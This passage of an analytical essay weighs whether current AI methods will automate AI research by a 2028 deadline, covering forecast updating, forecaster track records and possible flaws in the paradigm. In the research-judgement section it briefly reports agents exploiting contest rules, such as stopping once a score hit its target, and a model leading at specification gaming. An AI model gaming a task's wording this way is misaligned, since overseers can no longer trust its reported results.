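|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They would almost surely be on time | 30 | 30 | 4 | 0 | 36 | 10% |
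| They could easily take some years longer | 30 | 30 | 8 | 12 | 20 | 20% |
| They would arrive by the end of 2029 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 10 | 75% |

The bottom row is like the desk with three drawers, where the last drawer is the best bet. The forecaster in the top row expects the chance of automation to drop sharply after the end of 2028. That takes either very precise knowledge of the timetable or a reason why the opportunity should close then. Slower growth in compute would be such a reason, but it would probably not hold back progress much before the early 2030s.

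If a forecaster is unsure of the timetable, the forecast should fall gradually as the date passes. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives each author's separate forecast for the Automated Coder. Their model gave Halstead about a 70% chance of reaching this milestone by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He found that too confident, partly because of unknown obstacles, and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%. If January 2030 passes without the milestone, his figures imply a 50% chance of reaching it in the next five years, since 20 of the remaining 40 percentage points fall in that period. The average yearly chance of reaching it, given that it hasn't happened yet, would fall from about 24% before January 2030 to about 13% in the five years after.

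Halstead's milestone is easier than Clark's, and his forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, so only the shapes of their forecasts are comparable. Someone who gave Halstead's 60% for 2030, but agreed with Clark that missing that date would make a flaw 90% likely, could give at most 64% for 2035 with current methods. Asking forecasters for a second probability, for a date five years after the first, therefore quickly shows whether they expect the chance of success to drop sharply once the first date passes.

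A miss can also make a forecaster less certain about when the milestone will come. When a reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should narrow its range of dates, it answered that it should on average, but that the range might widen if the milestone began to look further off. Compute and the research workforce grow more slowly in later years, which spreads the remaining probability over more years.

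After a missed date, the odds for the next year rise if AI keeps getting closer to the milestone and the forecaster has little doubt that current methods are enough to reach it. Someone who sees AI doing 90% of a laboratory's research at the end of 2028, and thinks the remaining 10% is the same kind of work, might reasonably consider 2029 the most likely year for full automation.

Doubt about the methods should also grow as evidence comes in over the two and a half years before the deadline, instead of appearing all at once at the end of 2028. A forecaster who accepts Clark's inference and dates, and starts with a 36% chance that the methods are flawed, should raise it to 51% if 2027 passes without the milestone and to 90% if 2028 does too.

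### Measuring the pace before the deadline

A forecaster can learn much more than this by comparing progress with a detailed schedule. Kokotajlo recommends writing a concrete scenario, waiting, and then estimating how fast events are moving compared with the scenario. The forecaster then moves the remaining dates earlier or later in proportion.

The group did this with *AI 2027*, which it published in April 2025. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues judged that reality was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. At 75%, they calculated, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Kokotajlo added that at 60% it would be early 2028. Both dates fit a milestone about 20 months into the scenario, since

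20 / 0.75 ≈ 27 months and 20 / 0.6 ≈ 33 months.

The group's full range of 70% to 90% would put the milestone between about February and September 2027.

Clark published no month-by-month path, but suppose someone had written one in May 2026, with the milestone 31 months away in December 2028. Suppose also that by December 2027, 19 months later, AI has only reached the point the path gave for month 14. The pace is 14/19, or 74%, of what was forecast. At that pace, the remaining 17 months of progress will take about 23 months, which moves the forecast to November 2029. By December 2028, the forecaster will have expected to miss the deadline for a year, so they will learn little from the miss itself. They would have more reason to suspect a paradigm flaw if the pace had dropped from 90% to 70% to 40% at successive checks than if it had stayed at 74%.

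The weak point is the choice of measures. The scenario's biggest error was about public attention to AI, which rose much less than predicted on the survey question the group had chosen. A commenter later pointed out that public attention does not make AI improve faster, and that leaving it out would have produced earlier dates. Progress on AI's uplift to software research also looked slow, but partly because the group had since lowered its estimate of the starting uplift.

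The method also assumes a constant pace. METR reported in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) then calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the AI-driven part of this speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Progress that is behind schedule can still be faster than planned, and in that case extrapolating from the average pace so far gives a date that is too late.

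Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disagrees that progress has sped up. He compares *AI 2027* with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or extrapolations from METR's tests would predict. Naam thinks that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks over messy ones, and that the gap is widening. But he used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable detail, while METR's estimate covers only Anthropic and relies on well-specified tests. Naam and METR could both be right if AI is speeding up at checkable work but progressing slowly at other work. The date of full automation would then depend on the other work.

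### Forecasters who moved both ways

The *AI 2027* team has changed its dates in public for a year and a half. According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), the team moved its forecasts later during 2025, towards FutureSearch's more cautious date of 2032 for AI that can do any coding task as well as the best engineer. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median (the date by which he gave a 50% chance) was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032.

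The forecasts then moved earlier. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The dates changed partly because METR's time horizon was doubling every four months, not every five and a half as the team had assumed. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of how capable an AI must be to reach the milestone. FutureSearch moved its date by a year, to 2031. By November, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors all thought that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029.

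A forecaster can reasonably move a date later and then earlier. A forecaster who can predict that next quarter's evidence will bring the date forward should bring it forward now, so revisions should cancel out on average. For example, suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance that AI research is automated by the deadline, which would rule out a flaw in the paradigm, and a 40% chance that it is not, which would raise the chance of a flaw to 90%. The forecaster should then put the chance of a flaw at 36% today. The size of the revisions matters more for Clark's claim. If well-informed people can move a date by a year and a half in one quarter, nobody knows the timetable well enough to say that sound methods that have not automated AI research by the end of 2027 would have an 88% chance of doing so in 2028.

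Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, moved his forecast later after AI missed a smaller milestone. He had seen fairly good arguments that AI might complete eight-hour tasks half the time by August 2025, because developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. Instead, the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024, which was a smaller speedup than the arguments suggested. By February 2026, METR's figure had reached 12 hours, so current methods had passed the eight-hour level within six months of missing it.

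Greenblatt then erred in the other direction. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected much acceleration either.

Larger groups of forecasters did well on some questions and badly on others. Epoch AI reviewed the predictions that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030.

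| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (RE-Bench, human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Real software issues (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple computer use (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Hacking competitions (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
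| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the next year's benchmark scores about as well as people who expected such machines later. A good record on benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of who is right about the date of automated research, because two people can agree about every score in the table and still disagree about whether those scores bring it closer.

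In October 2026 Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that most had underestimated progress. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the general public were the furthest off. AI experts did better but also underestimated progress. Todd had predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. Only the leaders of AI companies overestimated progress, and only slightly. Clark is one of those leaders, so the general tendency to underestimate AI is a poor reason to expect his prediction to come true on time.

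Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes recommendations that Anthropic sent to the White House in March 2025. Anthropic expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities matching those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. The passage gives no probability, so nobody can calculate how much a miss should lower confidence. But if the spring of 2027 passes without such systems and models are still improving at twice their old speed, few people will conclude that the methods have failed.

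### What the November rush got wrong

METR's report led many other people to shorten their forecasts. However, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence. One sceptic of an intelligence explosion complained that the report "is missing too much".

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the changes but thought many people were only making a change they should have made months before. Anthropic and OpenAI had already said that their research was speeding up, so an outside report confirming it should have surprised few people. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He wrote that it would be "surprising to me but not shocking" if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody slowed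 development.

Mowshowitz views a missed date differently from Clark, though both expect fast progress. He argues that past measurements are noisy and progress compounds, so a small error in the rate of acceleration can move the date a long way. He advises making only plans that work whether or not the decisive events come in 2027.

### "They were wrong before"

If Clark's deadline passes, some people will say that AI forecasters have been wrong too often to deserve attention. Scott Alexander answered this kind of complaint on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, with a story about a doctor whose patient wants to take an experimental drug. The doctor warns that nobody knows whether 100 mg is safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor never predicted that any particular dose would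 kill, so the earlier warnings were not failed predictions.

The more confidently a forecaster predicted an event, the more trust they should lose when it doesn't happen. Alexander compares a theory that each provocation of an enemy has a 2% chance of causing disaster with a theory that it has no chance. Someone who starts out thinking the two equally likely should still give the 2% theory a 48.5% chance after three provocations without a disaster. A forecaster who had put the chance of disaster at 98% each time would have lost nearly all credibility after one.

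The same arithmetic works for Clark. Suppose a reader trusts his 60% for the end of 2028 and Redwood's 30% equally. After a miss, the weight on Clark should be

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.7) ≈ 36%.

If both gave the same odds for another date and it passed too, his weight would fall to 25%, which is still far too high to ignore him. If he had said 98% for 2028, one miss would have cut his weight to 3%.

Alexander limits his defence to events that must happen eventually and grow likelier with time, such as the death of Fidel Castro. If a pundit wrongly predicts that Castro will die this year, the right response is to go back to the life-expectancy tables, which give a higher chance for next year. A claim that a political party will abolish elections if it wins is different, because that is not bound to happen. Alexander puts powerful AI in the same class as Castro's death, since it would be strange if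 AI were still weak in 2500.

It is plausible that AI of some kind is bound to automate research eventually, just as Castro was bound to die and Holmes's pearl had to be in one of the busts. But Clark's claim is about current methods, which may never automate research, just as the letter may not be in the desk. Repeated misses should therefore steadily lower the chance that today's methods will automate research, while barely affecting the belief that some future AI will.

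A related complaint is that the milestone is always a few years away. This can be an honest forecast. If the hazard is a steady 20% a year, the median date is always about three years off, so the forecaster has to move it a year later every year. A date that recedes faster than the calendar is more suspicious, because it means the forecaster's odds for the near future are falling. Lifland's median for superhuman coding was 2030 when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025 and early 2032 nine months later, so his near-term odds fell over that period. They recovered most or all of that loss in April 2026.

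## What the current methods might lack

Clark did not name the flaw, but people have proposed several candidates, and 2026 brought new evidence on nearly all of them. A weakness matters to Clark's forecast only if AI research depends on the missing ability, and some well-known weaknesses of AI hardly affect research. Those that do matter could block automated research altogether or only make it slower and more expensive.

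### Original ideas

Pretraining teaches a network to predict what people have already written, so it gives really new ideas a low probability. Reinforcement learning can reward a new idea, but only if the model happens to produce it and its developers can tell that it is good. If this is a flaw in the paradigm, we would expect models to apply and combine known methods well but never invent something as new as the transformer.

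Until recently, it was fairly accurate to say that AI models could find known results but not make major discoveries. In October 2025, senior people at OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved several open mathematical problems. Mathematicians quickly pointed out that it had found existing solutions in old papers. Kevin Weil, who leads OpenAI's science team, had joined in the boasting. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI manager Weil*, in January 2026 he did not think that models could make groundbreaking discoveries yet.

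Four months later, The Decoder reported, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Erdős proposed in 1946 that the number of pairs of points in a plane that can lie exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The model proved that it can grow faster than he proposed, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The mathematician Terence Tao had warned that many of Erdős's problems had never had systematic attention, but mathematicians had worked on this one for decades.

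In October OpenAI published solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, using an average of about three hours of high-end computing per problem, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #189*. In November Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the machine-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. These results show that current methods can do original work in at least one field.

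The remaining doubt is about other fields. Clark conceded in May that mathematics and computer science might be exceptions, unusually open to AI invention. Their great advantage is that ideas are cheap to check. If only one in a thousand of a model's ideas is good and each check costs $100, finding the good idea costs $100,000. If each check costs $1 million, finding it costs $1 billion, and the same model looks uncreative.

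AI research covers nearly that whole range. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, a contestant can test a change in a couple of minutes. At the frontier, METR points out, a developer may not learn how well a new pretraining method works until it has spent millions of dollars on compute. Researchers narrow the gap by testing ideas on small models first, and some of those ideas also work on larger ones. Contestants invented Muon, a training algorithm, for the speedrun, and developers have since used it in frontier-scale models such as Kimi K2, according to METR (2026).

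AI systems have begun to search for new model architectures too. AI Central's *Self-Improvement* describes ASI-ARCH, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University that ran 1,773 experiments and found 105 new designs for linear attention, a version of the operation transformers use to relate words to each other that needs less computation. The designs matched or beat the best existing ones in controlled tests. ASI-ARCH generated its own hypotheses, but it was improving a kind of attention that people had invented years earlier.

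At OpenAI, people still came up with most of the important ideas. Researchers in post-training and safety credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Pretraining researchers had developed some of their main ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said it had suggested important ideas.

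The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks generalise poorly beyond the kinds of examples they trained on, and that AI needs to combine them with symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules. A proof checker is such a program, so Marcus can cite the mathematical results as evidence. In 2025 he was already arguing that models which run ordinary code to help them reason had vindicated him. His critics reply that developers added these tools without leaving the paradigm. Both sides can be right, but a gap that engineers can fill by connecting a neural network to existing software will not delay AI research for long.

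A shortage of original ideas would slow automated research, mostly where ideas are expensive to test. It would block research only if some necessary kind of idea never appeared in any feasible number of attempts. AI's results in mathematics have made that harder to believe.

### Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities

If reinforcement learning only makes a model better at using abilities it learned in pretraining, the gains should run out once the model uses all those abilities reliably.

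*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tested this on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning by comparing base models with the same models after reinforcement learning. Each model made *k* attempts at a problem, and the problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with many attempts.

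An invented example shows how that can happen. A base model solves problem A in 10% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. Training narrows what the model tries, so it then solves A in 90% of attempts but never solves B. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 6% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model still solves only A.

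The same paper also showed that the base models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning, and concluded that the base model limits how well the trained model can reason. Distillation, in which a model learns from the output of a stronger one, did add new patterns of reasoning, which suggests that a network can learn new abilities after pretraining if its training includes examples of them.

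Later work disputed both the measure and the conclusion. Wen and colleagues objected in 2025 that a model with hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. When they counted only attempts with sound reasoning, the base models' advantage disappeared. The same year, a paper from Nvidia reported that much longer reinforcement learning produced strategies that the base model did not find even with extensive sampling. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, which sets the order of the training problems, can also extend a model's abilities beyond those of the base model.

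Even if the 2025 result holds for short problems, it may mean little for long ones. If a base model gets each step of a 100-step task right half the time, its chance of completing the task in one attempt is 0.5¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰, so no laboratory would ever see it succeed. If training raises the success rate to 99% a step, the model completes the task 37% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but the ability to do the whole task is, for practical purposes, new.

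Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, has a broader version of the worry. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2025 he said that models generalise far worse than people do. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, but has a less successful career than a gifted friend who practised for 100 hours. He suspected that companies design training problems to resemble the tests they want to do well on. He expected scaling to keep bringing improvements rather than stall, but with something important still missing. If he is right, scores would rise for years without research being automated.

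If the base model sets the limit, progress depends on pretraining. Pretraining at OpenAI has sped up sharply since early 2026, so this limit would slow automated research a little at most. Sutskever's version could slow it more, because researchers constantly face problems unlike those in any training set.

### Learning on the job

A new employee improves over months, but a deployed model's parameters stay fixed. It begins each task with what its developers trained into it and whatever text fits into its context window, the limited amount it can take in at once. Patel made this his main argument for longer timelines in a June 2025 essay. He compared it to teaching the saxophone by letting a student make one attempt, sending them away at the first mistake, and writing instructions for the next student, who has never touched the instrument. No notes would be good enough for the next student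 to play Charlie Parker. If he is right, agents should do well at jobs that need general knowledge and badly at jobs that depend on months of familiarity with one project.

AI research is partly a job of that second kind. METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun. One spent about 70 hours on a first record, mostly learning the system, and estimated spending another 500 hours over the year thinking and chatting about ideas. Neither reported finding improvements faster with experience, because the remaining ones kept getting harder to find. Without the experience, they would presumably have slowed down.

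Agents now do some of this learning within a single long task. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 autonomous attempts at a version of the speedrun, which the AI company Prime Intellect ran in August 2026. Claude Fable 5 worked for almost nine days and made as much progress after the first day as during it. The best models retested ideas that had failed earlier, after the rest of the recipe had changed. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, wrote its own software for launching and comparing experiments and kept using it. The agents kept everything they learned in notes and files, and their parameters did not change.

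François Chollet, a former Google researcher, has built tests around a related weakness. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, so a system that has practised every task in advance may be highly skilled without being very intelligent. The latest of his ARC-AGI tests, ARC-AGI-3, puts an AI in an unfamiliar game with no instructions or stated goal. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% on it. Its successor, Opus 5, scored 30.2% in July 2026 and solved five tasks that had defeated every earlier model, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. That is strong evidence against a fixed limit, but people can work out these games for themselves, so a score of 30% still leaves the kind of gap Chollet built the test to measure. He has changed his assessment as models improved, and in December 2024 he called OpenAI's o3 a genuine breakthrough in adapting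 to new tasks.

Unlike an ordinary employer, a laboratory can also train its next model on records of what the last one did, so that every copy learns from them. Agents may eventually do this for themselves, since GPT-6 Astra can already edit a language model's parameters in useful ways, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #193*. An inability to learn on the job would therefore slow automated research by roughly the time between one model and the next. It could block research only if the missing knowledge were of a kind that can't be recorded, and most of what happens in AI research is recorded on a computer.

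### Mistakes on long tasks

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, popularised a short argument in 2023 that language models cannot be reliable. A model writes one fragment of text at a time. If each step has a chance *e* of an error that ruins the answer, the chance that an answer of *n* steps is right is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

Under LeCun's formula, a model with an error rate of 3% per step completes a 100-step task only 5% of the time. The formula assumes that no later step can repair an earlier one. If the model notices and fixes 95% of its errors, the effective error rate falls to 0.15% and it completes the same task 86% of the time. Critics of the formula therefore argue that success depends on whether a model can catch its own mistakes.

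Models still make surprising mistakes. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) designed *Humanity's First Exam* to measure the lowest level of performance that a user can depend on, whereas most benchmarks measure the highest a model can reach. They collected elementary errors that people had posted on social media, used them to define 23 basic skills, and wrote new questions, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if it was simple, familiar and shocking to get wrong, and if at least one of five leading models failed it in at least one of four tries. Each question they kept became part of a family of four close variants, and the test has 544 questions in total.

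Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and could solve every family of questions given several tries. When they had to be right on repeated tries and on all the variants, they averaged 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between what a model could do and what it did consistently ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed in May or June, so the test exaggerates how often models fail at simple things. It can still fairly compare how often models succeed once with how often they succeed reliably. In *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, Kelly (2026) reports that models made significant progress on the test within six months, which we would expect if the errors come from current models and not from the paradigm.

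Errors do not seem to compound on long tasks as LeCun's formula predicts. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If every hour carried the same risk of a fatal error, doubling the length of the tasks would have squared the success rate, reducing it from 46% to 21%. In March the rates were 23% and 13%, and the same assumption predicts 5% for the longer tasks. Part of the difference may come from how staff choose which long tasks to hand over, but agents do seem to recover from many of their mistakes.

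Current models recover from mistakes best when something else detects them. Theo Browne, a software developer, had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the compiler for the programming language TypeScript in another language. The result had 1.3 million lines, took two weeks and about $24,000, and passed all 181,711 tests carried over from the original, according to AI Central. Browne never read the code, but the tests checked it for him because any serious mistake made one of them fail.

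AI research has fewer such tests. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

Unreliability already slows automated research, and it could prevent AI from meeting the strictest wordings of the milestone, since someone would still have to be available to catch errors. But the success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled in seven months, which suggests that unreliability is not a fixed limit.

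### Sight and the physical world

LeCun's larger objection is that text is a poor way to learn how the world works. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that builds "world models", systems that learn to predict what will happen next in a physical scene. He argues that an AI needs such a model to plan its actions well, and that scaling up language models will not produce one.

There is good evidence that models see poorly. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam, and giving models more time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, found consistent weaknesses in tasks from reading text in images to following moving objects. Other spatial tests suggest that models can do better than people. *FlowBench* (2026) asked people and models to judge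 how a scene would change if an object moved. On questions about distances, such as whether one object is within a given range of another, people were right 71.3% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 85.6%. People often answered as if nothing had moved. People and models saw different subsets of the questions, so the figures are only indicative, but models can clearly learn some facts about space.

This weakness hardly matters for Clark's question. A robot that cooks dinner needs to see steam, but an AI researcher works on code and numbers, and can read a training run's results from a file without looking at the graph. Poor sight would hold back chip factories and chemistry laboratories, and might slow research on models that process images, but it would not affect most AI research. LeCun's claim about planning would matter if true, and the evidence on it comes from experiments on how agents conduct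 research.

### Research judgement

A researcher with poor judgement can write excellent code and run flawless experiments on ideas not worth testing. Judgement is hard to train because feedback is slow and ambiguous. A project can fail after three months for reasons unrelated to whether it was a good choice. If current methods cannot teach judgement, agents should do well until the easy improvements are used up, then run out of things to try while human researchers keep finding more.

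In July 2026, METR built a measure around that pattern called the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human produce the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. An agent that finds a few cheap improvements and then gets stuck has a short horizon.

METR estimated the labor behind the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes since May 2024. Two contributors reported spending about 140 hours on six of their records, for a combined speedup of 9.8%. METR used an AI model to estimate the hours behind the other records, then scaled the estimates up because they were lower than what the contributors reported. The result was about 16 hours for each 1% speedup, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

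METR then ran six agents, each with up to $10,000 over five days and 32 advanced graphics chips, starting from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 got a speedup of about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, or little more than a second. Their horizons were $2,300 and $3,300, while people had put an estimated $250,000 of labour into the contest.

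The speedrun's maintainer thought that about 70% of the two models' ideas were good enough to adopt, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 tried around 650 variants, largely of the same few settings. Some ideas exploited the rules, such as stopping as soon as a score reached the target. The maintainer's favourite was a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 found by timing each step of its own training runs.

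The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human effort. If a 1% speedup costs people only $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the agents' costs, and METR thinks a better setup would have been cheaper without finding much more. The starting recipe already included some improvements by AI agents, which left fewer for METR's agents to find. One of the contributors said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

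Newer models have done much better on a related contest, the speedrun's optimizer track, which counts training steps instead of seconds and allows changes mainly to the training algorithm. In Prime Intellect's August experiment on this track, agents had no internet access and were told only that a better method existed. They started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, while the human record was 2,600. The table shows the share of this 690-step gap that each model closed.

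| Model | After 24 hours | Best result | Length of best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |

Two runs of the same model typically ended the first day about 8 percentage points apart, so Opus 5 and Fable 5 were level at that stage. The gap between either of them and METR's two best models is too large to be noise. Prime Intellect found that nearly all the models had the same ideas, and that the better ones were better experimenters. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad result or mistook their own programming errors for flaws in it. Stronger models repeated borderline tests and removed parts of the recipe that had stopped helping. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that worked, it tried pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped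 together.

Those are real skills of judgement, consistent with Sherburn's finding that the best model now has more research taste than a human expert. But none of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning ingredients all resembled published ones. The agents largely rediscovered what people had already found, which is easier than what METR asked of them. Prime Intellect was surprised by the lack of novelty and could not tell whether it came from the narrow contest or from a limit of the models.

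In May, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had spent two weeks on the same track, and Opus took the record with 2,930 steps against 2,990 for the human baseline, according to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). Three months later the record was 2,600 steps. Models that are better at experiments can also be more prone to exploiting a task's wording. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* tested models on a contest to train an image classifier quickly and found Fable 5 ahead both at the task and at exploiting its wording, although Prime Intellect's hourly checks had found no cheating.

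People at OpenAI still make most of the research decisions. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), the company found that its agents' work grew between January and August in all six phases of research, from picking a direction to reporting the results, but that the agents still rarely did high-level planning. One pretraining researcher thought people were still better at telling which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

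Of the abilities that current methods might lack, judgement is the most likely to block the strict versions of the milestone, because choosing what to work on is the last part of research that people hand over. Before then, agents can take over a large share of the work, and research can speed up a great deal. Mowshowitz reported in November that Anthropic's stock market filing includes a warning that the company may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI. People at Anthropic still set the direction of the research.

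METR's expenditure horizon offers a way to see the remaining gap close. The horizon exists only because an agent's returns fall off faster than a person's as spending rises. If that stopped being true across all of frontier AI research, people would not become the better buy at any budget, and METR notes that AI research would then be automated under many definitions.

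## Whether a flaw would stop progress or only delay it

If one of these gaps is a real flaw and AI runs into it in 2028, human invention would, according to Clark, have to move things forward. He did not say how long that would take. People invented the transformer in 2017 and reasoning models in 2024, and AI kept improving before and after both. If the next invention came as quickly, Clark would be right about the flaw, but few people outside the laboratories would notice it.

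Guesses about the length of the delay range from months to decades. Nesov, who expects spending on compute to level off by about 2029, writes in *Slowdown After 2028* that AI might take decades to reach crucial abilities if it has not reached them by then. A commenter on the post points out that people learn from far less data than models do, so AI does not necessarily need more text. But progress without more text depends on new methods, and researchers may not find them by 2027 or 2035.

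### The case for a short delay

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander argues that a flaw in the current paradigm would delay progress by months. He is answering people who say that language models can never become AGI, and that AGI is therefore too far off to worry about. He accepts the first claim for the sake of argument but disputes that the second follows from it.

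Alexander starts from a tree of past discoveries: neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human ratings in 2022 and reasoning in 2024. A replacement for today's methods would branch off from one of these. He thinks AGI will almost certainly be a neural network, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. Even sceptics such as LeCun and Marcus usually think the field went wrong at the transformer. So the missing invention is probably about as big as the transformer, or at worst as big as deep learning.

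To estimate the wait, he uses a rule of thumb known as Lindy's Law: the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on. The chance that something *t* years old lasts at least *s* more years is

*t* / (*t* + *s*).

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, which gives a 50% chance of a successor within nine years and a 25% chance within three. Deep learning was sixteen years old, which gives a 50% chance of a successor within sixteen years and a 25% chance within about five. Alexander notes that people who believe in current methods expect them to need about the same three to five years.

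Alexander then argues that the delay would be much shorter still. While scaling works, companies have no reason to risk money on untried designs, but he thinks they already have plenty of them. If scaling stopped working, he expects "a few months of confusion" while companies tried those designs. The new method would then catch up quickly because the computers already exist, whereas developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up. He expects progress to resume where it stopped and at the same rate, so a forecaster who extends today's trend could be right even if today's methods fail.

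These steps support one another less than they seem to, because the median wait is nine years under the age rule but only a few months based on the shelved ideas. Alexander calls the rule a useful upper bound, since AI has gained researchers at an unprecedented rate. But anyone who doubts the shelved ideas has only the nine-year estimate to rely on.

### What the age rule assumes

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a version of the rule in 1993. He reasoned that an observer has no grounds for thinking they have arrived at a special moment in a thing's life, so there is a 50% chance that they are in the first half of it.

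Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, shows that this reasoning predicts nothing once the observer knows the age. What matters then is what they already believed about how long such things last, with the durations that are now impossible struck out. The rule is correct for one particular belief, in which the chance of lasting beyond *t* years is proportional to 1/*t*. The chance of lasting *s* more years, after reaching *t*, is then

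(1/(*t* + *s*)) ÷ (1/*t*) = *t* / (*t* + *s*).

Someone who believes this has no idea whether the thing typically lasts days, decades or millennia. Caves recommends the rule only to people in that position, because it can fail badly when a typical time scale is known. He offered Gott $1,000 bets, at two to one in Gott's favour, that each of six dogs over ten years old would not live to twice its age. Gott declined, and would have lost all six. The rule also predicted too long a wait for the Chicago White Sox, who won baseball's World Series in 2005 for the first time since 1917. It gave them a 10% chance of winning between 1996 and 2005, compared with 26% if every team had an equal chance each year.

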